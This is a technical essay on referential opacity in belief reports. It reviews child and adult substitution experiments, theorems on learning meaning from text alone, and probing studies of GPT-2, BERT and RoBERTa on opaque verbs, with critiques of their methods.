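Apperly also gave his substitution question to 33 students aged 17 and 18, to check that people close to adulthood read it as he intended. Thirty (91%) said that Heinz did not know there was a present in the box, but only 25 (76%) said that he did not know there was an eraser. Apperly suggests that some students thought one could tell by looking that the die was an eraser. If so, they disagreed about what Heinz knew, not about whether the substitution was valid.

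These figures suggest that most people near adulthood read such questions de dicto without prompting, but the check was small and had only two items. Apperly did not vary what the students heard about Heinz's knowledge or how the question was worded, so his data can't show how much either would change adults' answers. He also did not test names, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many adults would reject the Lois Lane inference.

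Bio and Khemlani argue in *Naïve epistemics* that even adults make systematic mistakes about what others know and believe, and note that they have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they judge someone else's beliefs. Participants in a substitution task know that the two descriptions fit one object, so they might wrongly assume that the character knows this too.

Bio and Khemlani also question whether people reason by closure. Suppose Olga knows that there is an ace in the deck, and that if there is an ace there is also a queen. We can sensibly conclude that she knows there is a queen. Closure also implies that she knows there is a queen or a king, but Bio and Khemlani find this conclusion unacceptable because no king appears in the premises. The inference about Jimmy, who knows that Superman is Clark Kent, seems closer to the queen inference, since its conclusion uses only what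 is in the premises. Adults would probably accept it, but that needs testing.

### What a comparison with models should hold constant

People and models should read the same story and answer the same question. In Apperly's first experiment, five-year-olds answered 69% of identity questions correctly but only 16% of substitution questions. If a model answers identity questions and people answer substitution questions, the difference between their scores is weak evidence about opacity. Comparisons should also account for guessing, since a child who guesses between two boxes is right half the time, while a child who always says "yes" fails every substitution question.

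The story should state what the believer knows, since Apperly's students seem to have disagreed about what the believer knew in the die story. It also needs a second version in which the believer knows that both descriptions fit the same object, to identify readers who reject every substitution. A matched false-belief item, with the same characters and locations but only one description of the object, would show whether an error comes from the second description or from difficulty following the story.

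Huemer's results are also a reason to keep the order of events constant. A written story can make clear whether the character sees the object or only hears about it, and whether this happens before or after the reader learns the object's second identity. The order made no reliable difference to children who passed second-order tasks, so it may not affect adults, but it is easy to keep the same for people and models.

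Most of the children's items used words for kinds of object, such as "die" and "eraser", whereas the Lois Lane inference uses names. A model test with names therefore needs new human data, preferably from adults who read the same text. The children's scores also would not support a claim that a model performs "like a six-year-old", because six-year-olds' success depended on the question. In Apperly's third experiment, every six-year-old passed the identity question about a die, but about a third of them chose the wrong box for Heinz with the same die.

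## Whether opaque constructions can be learned from text alone

The children in Apperly's experiments could feel the die and watch Heinz look into the box, whereas a language model learns mostly from text. Nobody has proved that this prevents a model from learning when one name may replace another after "believes". The main theoretical results concern a simpler kind of language, in which every expression means the same thing wherever it occurs. A learner with access to enough true equalities can work out which expressions in such a language have the same meaning. English is not such a language, partly because of belief reports, but that does not make it unlearnable.

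### Learning meaning from equalities

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In one of their thought experiments, a system is trained on a vast amount of program code but not on the results of running it. They conceded that code sometimes contains tests. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" checks that two expressions have the same value, and programmers usually write tests that pass, so these lines are evidence of what the code does.

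Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. Their learner can query an oracle, a black box that always answers correctly. The oracle receives two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, which is the text to the left and right of a gap. It returns 1 if the expressions have the same denotation in that gap and 0 if they do not:

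$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The double brackets stand for the denotation, the value an expression of the language L has in a given context. In arithmetic, for example, the oracle returns 1 for "4" and "2+2" in every context. Merrill and colleagues intend the oracle as a generous stand-in for real text, where true statements of equality are presumably more common than false ones.

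The learner succeeds if it can eventually do without the oracle. A program μ first turns each expression into a representation, using as many queries as it needs. Another program, δ, then receives two representations and a context, and has to decide without any queries whether the expressions have the same denotation there:

$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \iff \delta(\mu_L(e), \mu_L(e') \mid \kappa)$$

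A pair of programs emulates a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class. The same pair has to work for the whole class because the learner has no advance information about which language it will face. In a probing experiment, the pretrained model corresponds to μ and the probe to δ.

Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same denotation in every context where it can occur, including on its own. This is a property of a whole language, unlike referential transparency, which is a property of a position in a sentence. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, since "2+6" always denotes 8. Python is not, because "x" has a different value after "x = 2" than after "x = 3".

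They prove that a learner can emulate the class of all strongly transparent languages. The proof describes a method:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest.
2. To represent an expression e, go down the list and query the oracle about e and each string, with no surrounding context. Stop at the first string that has the same denotation as e. The search always ends, because e itself is on the list.
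3. Use that string's position in the list as the representation of e.
4. Two expressions with the same denotation lead to the same string and get the same number, while expressions with different denotations get different numbers. So δ only has to check whether two numbers are equal.
5. The oracle has compared the expressions only on their own, but in a strongly transparent language the result also holds in every other context.

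Belief reports would cause trouble at step 5. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same denotation on their own, they get the same number, so δ would treat them as interchangeable even after "Lois believes that."

A similar method works for entailment, the relation that matters in NLI. It represents each expression as a table of the oracle's answers about the expression and every string up to it in the list, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

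Without strong transparency, a learner can fail no matter how many queries it makes. Merrill and colleagues show this with a family of small programming languages that differ only in a secret number M. Each program prints either whether some number n is smaller than M or "True". If M is infinite, the comparison and "True" always have the same value. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000, and the comparison was true every time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, and the learner will store the same representations in both cases. But for n = 2,000, the comparison is true in one language and false in the other, so δ must be wrong about one of them. Trying more values only moves the problem to larger numbers.

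The learner fails because it does not know M. Anyone who knows M can run every program in the language. Merrill and colleagues note that for any single language with computable denotations, some pair of programs emulates it. They add that if n has an upper limit, a learner can find out enough about M with a modest number of queries, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Their result therefore shows that for some families of languages, no learner succeeds on every member, but not that English belongs to such a family.

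### Why a language with opaque contexts is not strongly transparent

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, connected this theory to belief reports. Let l and r be the text to the left and right of a gap, and let λ² be the empty context, so that an expression in λ² stands on its own. A context is referentially opaque if there are two expressions, e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, that can both fill the gap and satisfy two conditions:

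$$[\![e_1 \mid \lambda^2]\!] = [\![e_2 \mid \lambda^2]\!] \qquad \text{and} \qquad [\![l\,e_1\,r \mid \lambda^2]\!] \neq [\![l\,e_2\,r \mid \lambda^2]\!]$$

In their example, l is "Lois Lane believes", r is "is a hero", and the two expressions are "Superman" and "Clark Kent". One such pair is enough to make the context opaque, even if many other substitutions in it are harmless.

Their theorem is that a compositional language with an opaque context cannot be strongly transparent. They call a language compositional if some function f computes the meaning of a sentence from the meanings that its parts have in that sentence. The proof is by contradiction:

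1. Suppose that a language is compositional and strongly transparent, and that the context formed by l and r is opaque.
2. By compositionality, f computes the meaning of "l e<sub>1</sub> r" from the meanings of l, e<sub>1</sub> and r in that sentence.
3. By strong transparency, l and r keep their meanings when e<sub>2</sub> replaces e<sub>1</sub>. Both e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> also mean in the sentence what they mean on their own.
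4. On their own, e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> have the same meaning. The replacement therefore changes none of the inputs to f.
5. The two sentences must then have the same meaning, but in an opaque context they have different meanings. So the language cannot be strongly transparent.

The theorem does not rule out a model learning English. As Wu and colleagues note, strong transparency is sufficient for emulation but not necessary. Their counterexample is a finite language, which a learner can master by checking every case. For example, a language consisting only of "Superman can fly", "Clark Kent can fly" and the two corresponding reports about Lois's beliefs would contain an opaque context, but a learner could determine all its equalities with a handful of queries.

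Larger languages need not be a problem either, because δ takes the context as an input along with the two representations. A representation of "Superman" could record both the man and Lois's way of identifying him. In "Superman can fly", δ would compare only the men, and after "Lois believes that" it would also compare the ways of identifying them, while the representations themselves stayed the same. Transformers are even less restricted, since their vectors for "Superman" can differ from one sentence to the next.

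Belief reports are one kind of context-dependence that keeps English from being strongly transparent, but there are more ordinary kinds. In slides for a talk about the paper, Wu and colleagues give the examples "His corgis run" and "Today, some corgis ran", where "his" and "today" refer to different people and days on different occasions.

### Whether the two names mean the same on their own

The proof works only if the two expressions have the same meaning outside the report. Wu and colleagues admit in a footnote that one could deny this for "Superman" and "Clark Kent". They follow a textbook by Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer, in which an expression normally contributes its extension but contributes its intension under words such as "believes". On this approach, "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" have the same meaning on their own, but belief reports containing them can differ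 in meaning, so the context is opaque.

If the meaning of an expression is its intension everywhere, the standard examples no longer satisfy the definition. "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" have different meanings on their own. If Kripke is right about names, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same meaning, but so do the two reports about Lois. A Fregean who treats a name's sense as its meaning everywhere would say that the two names differ in meaning on their own. Frege's own account fits the theorem better, because in it a name's reference changes under a belief verb.

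Merrill and colleagues also considered writers whose beliefs are incomplete or conflict with each other's. If many people write the text, and an equality counts as asserted when even one of them accepts it, the asserted equalities don't determine which expressions have the same meaning. This could matter for opacity, because some writers, like Lois, will not know that two names belong to one person.

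Merrill and colleagues claim that their main theorems still apply to a single writer who asserts only what holds in every world compatible with her beliefs. Their proof counts a sentence as true overall if it is true in all of these worlds, and as false overall otherwise. It then wrongly assumes that two sentences have the same overall value exactly when they agree in every world. Suppose there are two worlds, and one sentence is true only in the first while another is true only in the second. Both are false overall, yet they disagree in both worlds. Comparing the sentences' intensions instead of their overall values avoids the mistake.

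### An experiment with two artificial languages

The theorems do not show what real models learn, so Wu and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences combine T (true) and F (false) using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), as in ((¬T)∨(T∧T)). This language is strongly transparent. They then made a variant with the same symbols and grammar, in which negation has a side effect. Each (¬T) turns every T on the other side of its "and" or "or" into F, and each (¬F) turns every F there into T.

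The variant has its own failures of substitution. On their own, (T∧T) and (¬F) are both true in either language. Now put each of them into the gap in ((¬T)∨ __ ):

- With (¬F), the sentence is true in both languages.
- With (T∧T), it is true in the transparent language but false in the variant, where (¬T) turns both Ts into F.

So two expressions with the same value on their own can give sentences different values, as Wu and colleagues' definition of opacity requires. But unlike in the case of Lois, the string alone determines whether the substitution works, regardless of what anyone knows.

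The two models had about 87 million parameters each. One used the GPT-2 architecture and was trained to predict the next symbol, and the other used the RoBERTa architecture and was trained to fill in hidden symbols. For each language, they were trained on 819.2 million sequences, each made of two sentences with the same truth value joined by an equals sign. These sequences substituted for the oracle's answers. T and F never appeared alone on one side of the equals sign, so the training data contained no direct statement that a sentence was true.

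Wu and colleagues then froze the models and trained a probe to judge whether two new sentences had the same truth value. The simple probe used one fixed summary of each sentence, such as the vector at its last position. Another version also learned which positions to give more weight. The researchers also tested the models directly, without a probe. They gave the model a sentence, an equals sign and one of five short template expressions with a gap, such as (T∧ __ ), and checked whether it gave T or F the higher probability in the gap.

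The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%. The spread is the standard deviation over five training runs for the probe and over the five templates for direct evaluation.

| Model and test | Transparent language | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-like, simple probe | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 79.9 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-2-like, weighted probe | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 82.5 ± 20.9 |
| GPT-2-like, direct evaluation | 97.0 ± 6.8 | 91.1 ± 19.9 |
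| RoBERTa-like, simple probe | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 49.5 ± 0.1 |
| RoBERTa-like, weighted probe | 63.8 ± 1.7 | 49.7 ± 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-like, direct evaluation | 95.4 ± 4.7 | 50.4 ± 0.8 |

Probes on untrained models with the same designs scored about 50% throughout, so the probes had not simply learned the task by themselves.

Although the variant is not strongly transparent, the GPT-2-like model clearly learned a good deal about it. The simple probe's score fell by 19 points, but the direct evaluation score fell by only six, which is small compared with the differences between templates. The large spread for the weighted probe comes mainly from one failed run that scored about 50%, while the other four averaged about 91%. None of these spreads measures how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

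On the transparent language, a simple probe of the RoBERTa-like model scored no better than guessing, yet the model itself filled the gap correctly 95.4% of the time. A probe can therefore miss information that a model uses. Wu and colleagues also relied on a simple probe when they later tested GPT-2 and BERT on English sentences, so it may have missed information there too. On the variant, the RoBERTa-like model failed every test.

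Merrill and colleagues' theorem does not predict the lower scores on the variant. The probe compared whole sentences, and in the variant a whole sentence's truth value does not depend on anything outside it. The method in their proof would therefore classify these sentences correctly in both languages. The variant may be harder because a model has to keep track of which symbols have changed their values. Its sentences were also slightly longer, averaging 51.7 symbols compared with 48.6. Testing a strongly transparent language with equally complicated rules would help separate the effect of context-dependence from that of difficulty.

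### The effect of the training pairs

Success on the transparent language depended heavily on which equalities the training data contained. When the GPT-2-like model saw only pairs of the form a=b, the simple probe scored 50.5%. Adding the reversed pair, b=a, made no difference (50.3%). Adding a=a and b=b raised the score to 92.7%, and adding all three raised it to 98.8%. Reversed pairs therefore helped only when the data also contained statements that a sentence equals itself, although Wu and colleagues describe both kinds of addition as important.

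Ordinary English text does not state equalities so systematically. A text that says Superman is Clark Kent will seldom add that Clark Kent is Superman, and almost never that Superman is Superman. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason their results were worse on English than on the artificial variant. They did not test whether a small proportion of such statements, perhaps 1% of the training data, would be enough.

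### Later work on learning meaning from text

No one seems to have published an extension or correction of the theorem about opacity, but later experiments make it less plausible that context-dependence is a general barrier to learning. Merrill and colleagues use variables in a program as their example of something that breaks strong transparency. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to find the value of a variable by following up to four assignments, such as from "a" to "b" and from "b" to 7, while ignoring irrelevant ones. The model first guessed numbers at random, then favored early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chain systematically.

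That model was trained specifically to find the right value, which is easier than learning the rule from general text. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) studied models trained only to predict the next token of program code. Their internal states came to represent what the programs do, and an intervention experiment indicated that this information came from the model rather than the probe. Programs still differ from belief reports because code determines what each variable stands for, whereas a story may never state whether Lois knows that two names belong to one man.

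For natural language, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) replaces the oracle with the probabilities of sentences. It proves that if writers follow Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, a perfect model of these probabilities contains enough information to determine which sentences entail which. One norm is to avoid redundancy, so someone who has written "Lois believes that Superman can fly" would have little reason to add a sentence that follows from it. How often writers add "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is therefore evidence about whether the first sentence entails the second. This approach compares whole sentences, so names do not need to have the same meaning in every context. But only very short sentences are common enough for anyone to estimate their probabilities by counting, and the paper expresses doubt that the language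 models of its time could extrapolate well enough to longer ones.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real language models. The test identified entailments well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The researchers concluded that the original derivation had not properly accounted for how redundantly people write. Sentence probabilities seem to contain information about entailment, but these general results do not establish that the probabilities contain enough to settle the case of Lois.

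A different kind of limit comes from sentences that do not reveal what the speaker means. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use information theory to measure the uncertainty about a speaker's intended meaning M that remains after someone reads the utterance U. They divide it into two parts, where C is the context that speaker and listener share:

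$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. No representation of the utterance alone can remove either, however much text a model has trained on. In one test, six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters had to identify the pronoun in lines from Chinese television subtitles, where speakers often leave it out. The calculated upper limit on accuracy was about 93%. The models did little better than a simple rule that scored 85% by using the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" otherwise.

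The same reasoning applies to de re and de dicto readings. Suppose speakers intend half of all belief reports de re and half de dicto, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them. Then no reader, human or machine, could identify the intended reading from the report alone more than half the time. But Cheng and Cotterell count earlier sentences as part of the context, so this limit does not apply to a model that has just read a story about what Lois knows. They leave the limits for models that have such context to future work.

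## Probing GPT-2 and BERT for referential opacity

After their experiments on artificial languages, Wu and colleagues tested two models trained on ordinary English text, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. They asked whether the models' internal states distinguish positions where swapping co-referring expressions preserves truth from positions where it may not. On the sentences designed to test this, their probe did no better than guessing. The study is now somewhat dated, since the two models have only 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters. The result is also weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues suggest, because a simple probe can miss much of the information in a model's internal states and because the sentences never use "believes".

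### Building the sentence pairs

Each test item is a pair of sentences labelled "equivalent" or "non-equivalent". The sentences differ in one phrase, where one has a name and the other has a description of the same thing. Wu and colleagues avoided pairs of names such as "Superman" and "Clark Kent" because these are hard to collect and, if Kripke is right about names, hard to analyse in terms of intensions.

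They took their facts from LAMA, a dataset for testing factual knowledge in language models. To check whether a model associates Lao with Laos, for example, they gave it the text "The official language of Laos is known as" and kept the fact only if the model continued with "Lao". They also dropped every category of fact in which the model was right 25% of the time or less. Five categories remained: official languages, the original languages of films and TV shows, people's native languages, religions and capitals. This left 1,606 facts for GPT-2-XL and 2,962 for BERT-large. The paper illustrates the method with "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", but that pair doesn't fit any of the five categories.

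Templates turned the facts into sentences about "she" or "he". Wu and colleagues chose the verbs from earlier work in linguistics and checked them with native speakers.

| Template | Opaque verbs | Transparent verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Verb followed by an infinitive, as in "She wants to speak Lao" | wants, intends, hopes, begs, preferred, suggested | starts, begins, ceases, stops, managed, failed |
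| Verb followed directly by the phrase, as in "He speaks Lao" | dislikes | a verb that suits the category, such as "speaks" |

The templates produced 64,672 pairs for GPT-2-XL and 121,768 for BERT-large, over 90% of them with an infinitive. The fact about Laos, for example, becomes a test item as follows:

1. The template "[pronoun] [verb] to speak [entity]" is combined with "she" and "wants".
2. Filling the last gap with the name gives "She wants to speak Lao". Filling it with the description gives "She wants to speak the official language of Laos".
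3. "Wants" is on the opaque list, so the label is "non-equivalent". She may want to speak Lao without realising that it is the official language of Laos.
4. With "starts" instead of "wants", the label is "equivalent". If she starts to speak Lao, she starts to speak the official language of Laos, whether she realises it or not.

The labels treat "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" as equivalent, which they are only given that Lao is the official language of Laos. Laos could have had a different official language, so even these two sentences have different intensions. A model whose vectors faithfully reflected intensions would therefore represent a difference in both kinds of pair.

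The two phrases in a pair always co-refer, so the label depends only on the verb that governs the changed phrase. Predicting the label doesn't require checking whether Lao is the official language of Laos.

### Simple sentences and attractors

Wu and colleagues passed the two sentences of a pair through the model separately and kept one vector for each. For GPT-2-XL they used the vector at the last position, and for BERT-large the vector at a special marker that BERT adds to the start of every text. If u and v are the vectors for the two sentences, a bilinear probe in its basic form calculates a score

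$$s(u, v) = u^\top W v + b$$

and chooses a label according to whether the score is above or below zero. The probe multiplies each number in u by each number in v, gives every product a weight from the table W, and adds up the results and a constant b. Training adjusts only W and b.

On the simple sentences, the probe was 100% accurate for both models. But this shows very little, because a probe that only recognised the verb would get the same score. Pairs with "wants" were always labelled "non-equivalent" and pairs with "starts" were always labelled "equivalent", so one sentence of the pair was enough to find the label.

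In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs that were absent from its training data, but found that this did not solve the problem. The opaque verbs have similar meanings, so a probe trained on "wants" and "hopes" can recognise "intends" by its resemblance to them.

They therefore added an attractor, extra material that makes a shortcut based on single words fail. Every sentence now joined a clause containing an attitude verb to one containing an ordinary verb. The pairs below follow the pattern of the paper's examples.

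| First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to speak Lao and he speaks Danish. | She wants to speak the official language of Laos and he speaks Danish. | Non-equivalent |
| She wants to speak Lao and he speaks Danish. | She wants to speak Lao and he speaks the official language of Denmark. | Equivalent |

All four sentences contain "wants" and "speaks", so the probe can no longer get the answer from the presence of either verb. It has to use information about which verb governs the changed phrase.

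Wu and colleagues sampled 59,548 such pairs for GPT-2-XL and 119,540 for BERT-large, and used 80% of them to train the probe. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test pairs, averaged over ten training runs.

| Test pairs | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, both labels | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Coordinated, equivalent | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| Coordinated, non-equivalent | 15.5 | 29.6 |
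| Coordinated, both labels | 50.4 | 51.0 |

The probe answered "equivalent" for 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 84.5% of the non-equivalent ones, so its answers had almost nothing to do with the label. For BERT-large, the corresponding figures are 72.4% and 70.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the preference for "equivalent" may reflect how subtle the task is, since untrained people would probably give that answer too. But the probe learned from the labels, not from people's intuitions, so the preference may be a by-product of training on vectors that held little usable information about equivalence.

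A probe could solve the coordinated task without any information about what anyone wants or knows. Suppose the attitude verb can appear in either clause. Let x be +1 if it is in the first clause and −1 if it is in the second, and let y be +1 or −1 in the same way for the changed phrase. The pair is non-equivalent exactly when the two are in the same clause, which is when xy = 1. If weighted sums of the numbers in u and v give x and y, a bilinear probe can calculate their product:

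$$x = a^\top u,\quad y = c^\top v \quad\Rightarrow\quad xy = u^\top (a c^\top)\, v$$

The probe needed only the positions of the attitude verb and the description. Its failure suggests that at least one of these was not available in this form, or that training was too short for the probe to find it. Either explanation could apply to sentences that have nothing to do with opacity. A useful control would replace the attitude verbs with another class, such as verbs of eating, and test whether the probe can tell if the changed phrase belongs to one of those. If the probe failed there as well, its failure on "wants" would be little evidence about opacity in particular.

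### Similarity between the two sentences

Wu and colleagues also compared the vectors directly, without training a probe. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

They reasoned that if a model represents opacity, replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" should change the vector less after "starts" than after "wants". They used only simple sentences with an infinitive and tested whether average similarity differed between the six transparent and six opaque verbs.

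They used two significance tests. The permutation test split the twelve verbs into two groups of six in all 924 possible ways and counted how often the difference between the groups was at least as large as the one observed. The bootstrap test resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate how much the difference varies by chance. In both tests, a small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a large difference.

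| Vectors | Permutation test | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | p = 0.64 | p = 0.66 |
| BERT-large | p = 0.45 | p = 0.57 |
| BERT-large after BERT-flow | p = 0.03 | p = 0.49 |

The first two rows show no significant difference between the groups. As Wu and colleagues point out, this does not prove that there is none. With only six verbs in each group, a small difference would be hard to detect.

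The last row comes from a check on the method. Earlier research had found that the cosine similarity of BERT's sentence vectors matches human similarity judgments poorly. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test after applying BERT-flow, a correction that improves the match. The permutation test now found a significant difference, but it was opposite to the prediction, with non-equivalent pairs more similar than equivalent ones. A one-sided test of the predicted direction gave p = 0.99.

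This reversal is weak evidence because the bootstrap test on the same vectors found no significant difference. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. The templates kept the grammar and the facts the same for both groups, but the verbs differ in frequency, tense and meaning, and any of these could affect how much a change later in the sentence alters the vector. The similarity test also assumes that the model holds the facts fixed. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect the vector for "She starts to speak Lao" to be especially close to the vector for the version with the description.

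### Fine-tuning the whole model

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models could learn the distinction from labelled examples. They fine-tuned all of each model's weights on coordinated pairs and probed the resulting vectors in the same way as before. The probe still did no better than guessing with up to 10,000 examples, but with enough examples its accuracy approached 100% for both models.

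Wu and colleagues trained on each example only once, in batches of 256, so 10,000 examples gave the model about 39 weight updates. Repeating the same examples might have helped. The experiment cannot separate the effect of more examples from that of more training, so the failure at 10,000 examples does not show that the distinction is especially hard for the models to learn.

The later success also doesn't show that the models learned about opacity. Wu and colleagues warn that attractors rule out one obvious shortcut but not every shortcut, and that fine-tuning may have let the models exploit another.

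The paper's examples suggest one possible shortcut. In both of its coordinated pairs, the first sentence contains two names, and the second replaces one of them with a description. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, the second sentence alone determines the label. A fine-tuned model could learn to detect a description after "wants" or one of the other listed verbs and ignore the first sentence, without comparing meanings or recognizing that the two phrases co-refer.

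Pairs with different expressions would expose this shortcut. Some could have a description in both clauses of both sentences, so that the description's position no longer reveals what has changed. Others could replace "Lao" with "the official language of Japan", which makes the pair non-equivalent even after "speaks". Fine-tuning an untrained model of the same design would also show how much of GPT-2 and BERT's success depends on what they learned from English text.

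### What a single vector and a simple probe can miss

The coordinated result covers only one vector per sentence. GPT-2's last vector serves to predict the next token, and that prediction benefits little from information about whether "Lao" can be replaced without changing the sentence's truth. The model could keep this information in its vectors for "wants" or "Lao" without copying it to the end. BERT's marker has a similar limitation, because BERT learned to use it mainly to judge whether one passage follows another.

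GPT-2 and BERT processed the sentences separately, so they could not compare them as a person judging equivalence would. This removed another possible source of information, and the probe had to make the comparison using only a finished summary of each sentence.

In the artificial-language experiments, a stronger probe recovered some of the information that the RoBERTa-like model used but the simple probe missed. When Wu and colleagues added layers to the position-weighted probe, its score on the transparent language rose to as much as 83.4%, while the same probe still scored at chance on an untrained model. For the English sentences, they used the simple probe without position weights.

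The English probe also had far less training. The probes for the artificial languages made three passes through a million pairs in batches of eight, or 375,000 updates. The English probe made one pass through the coordinated pairs in batches of 256, or about 186 updates for GPT-2-XL and 374 for BERT-large. For the earlier probes, the learning rate increased gradually over the first 1,000 updates. If Wu and colleagues kept this setting for English, training ended before the learning rate reached its intended value.

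But the set-up could detect some distinctions. About 200 updates were enough for a perfect score on GPT-2-XL's simple sentences, and after fine-tuning the probe could also read the coordinated labels from a single vector per sentence. The distinction was therefore probably not prominent in the original models' sentence vectors. The models could still have represented it elsewhere, or in a form that the probe could not use. Researchers could look for it by studying individual tokens, or by changing internal states and observing the effect on the output.

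The results show only that Wu and colleagues' probe could not recover these labels from these vectors. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the models cannot fully emulate the meaning of natural language. The study also doesn't show how the models would have handled a substitution in their output, because the models were never asked a question about the sentences.

### What the sentences leave out

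The English dataset from Wu and colleagues contains neither "believes" nor a pair of names, although their conference poster illustrates the experiment with a pair of sentences about what Lois Lane believes. The dataset's seven opaque verbs express wanting, planning, asking or disliking, and six of them come before an infinitive, as in "She hopes to speak Lao". A model might treat "believes that" differently, for instance because its training data contains many more stories about mistaken beliefs than about someone who wants to speak a language under only one description.

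Some of the items are also questionable examples of opacity. If he dislikes Lao, many readers would accept that he dislikes the official language of Laos, whether or not he knows its status. With "suggested", the template produces the awkward sentence "She suggested to speak Lao". These two verbs appear in only a minority of the pairs, so they can't explain a score near 50%, but they add noise to the labels.

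A more serious limitation is that no item states what the person knows. Suppose she wants to speak Lao and knows that it is the official language of Laos. It is then natural to say that she wants to speak the official language of Laos. If she instead thinks the official language is French, the same report seems false on its de dicto reading. The dataset labels the pair "non-equivalent" without describing either situation, so it cannot show whether a model's internal states reflect how a particular person identifies something.

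Readers can also easily adopt the de re reading when no story specifies what the subject knows. Wu and colleagues had to invent such a story to explain their label for "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". In it, the woman is Gagarin's neighbour and wants to have dinner with him. She believes that the Earth is flat, takes no interest in space travel, and does not know that he has been to space. She would say that she wants to meet Gagarin but not that she wants to meet the first person in space.

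Wu and colleagues expect that untrained people would judge many of the opaque pairs equivalent, although people could easily learn the task. They report no human scores. When Apperly told students about Heinz and the die, most rejected the substitution, but his story made clear that Heinz had only looked at the object. If people accept the substitution in isolated sentences about Lao, training on their writing would do little to make a model represent those sentences as different in meaning.

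### Later work and a related test

No one appears to have published a replication of the English experiment or repeated it on larger models. Later work has tended to question chat models directly, as *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) does with sentences about intensions. The materials for a replication, including the facts and sentence pairs for both models, are public in Zhaofeng Wu's *transparency-data* on Hugging Face.

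The closest related experiment, in Kamath and Bradford's *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (2023), tested a version of RoBERTa with extra training in working out what pronouns refer to. A typical item was "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met [pronoun]". On the de re reading, there is a particular dentist whom the speaker could have met. On the de dicto reading, Mary believes only that some dentist is singing, so the speaker has introduced no actual dentist and the pronoun should refer to Mary.

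They compared 36 attitude verbs, such as "believes", with 12 perception verbs, such as "sees". They also replaced "a dentist" with "that dentist", which should refer to an actual person after either kind of verb. For each item they subtracted the model's score for the dentist from its score for Mary, so a higher number means a stronger preference for Mary. The table gives typical values across about a million items.

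| | "a dentist" | "that dentist" |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude verb, such as "believes" | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Perception verb, such as "sees" | 2.6 | −0.6 |

The model preferred Mary more strongly after attitude verbs and after "a", as the theory predicts, and both effects were statistically significant. But the effect of the verb was about as large with "that dentist" as with "a dentist" (4.7 points compared with 4.1), when it should have been much smaller because "that dentist" allows only the de re reading. Kamath and Bradford conclude that the model was sensitive to the verb and to the determiner separately but not to how they interact.

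This is loosely similar to the results for GPT-2 and BERT, where the probe could identify the kind of verb but not which phrase it governed. However, the pronoun test measures a model's output and never replaces one expression with another that refers to the same thing, so a model could pass it and still accept the Lois Lane inference. Kamath and Bradford also tested only one model on a narrow set of sentences, and they note that the difference between verbs might come from some peculiarity of perception verbs.

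## Inference datasets for belief verbs and what they test

Most items in the best-known inference datasets for belief verbs test whether a model infers that a reported belief is true, or that a second person shares it. The datasets do not test whether a model will swap one name for another after "believes". The closest they come to testing opacity is a single problem from the 1990s about what someone saw, where the swap is valid. Scores on these datasets are therefore mainly evidence about whether a model treats "believes p" as "p" or mixes up two believers.

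### The items in each dataset

A European project on computational semantics compiled FraCaS, a set of 346 short inference problems, in the 1990s. Only 13 of them concern attitudes, and two of these contrast "knew" with "believed". If Smith knew that the company ITEL had won a contract, then ITEL won it, but if he only believed that it had, the answer to whether ITEL won is "don't know".

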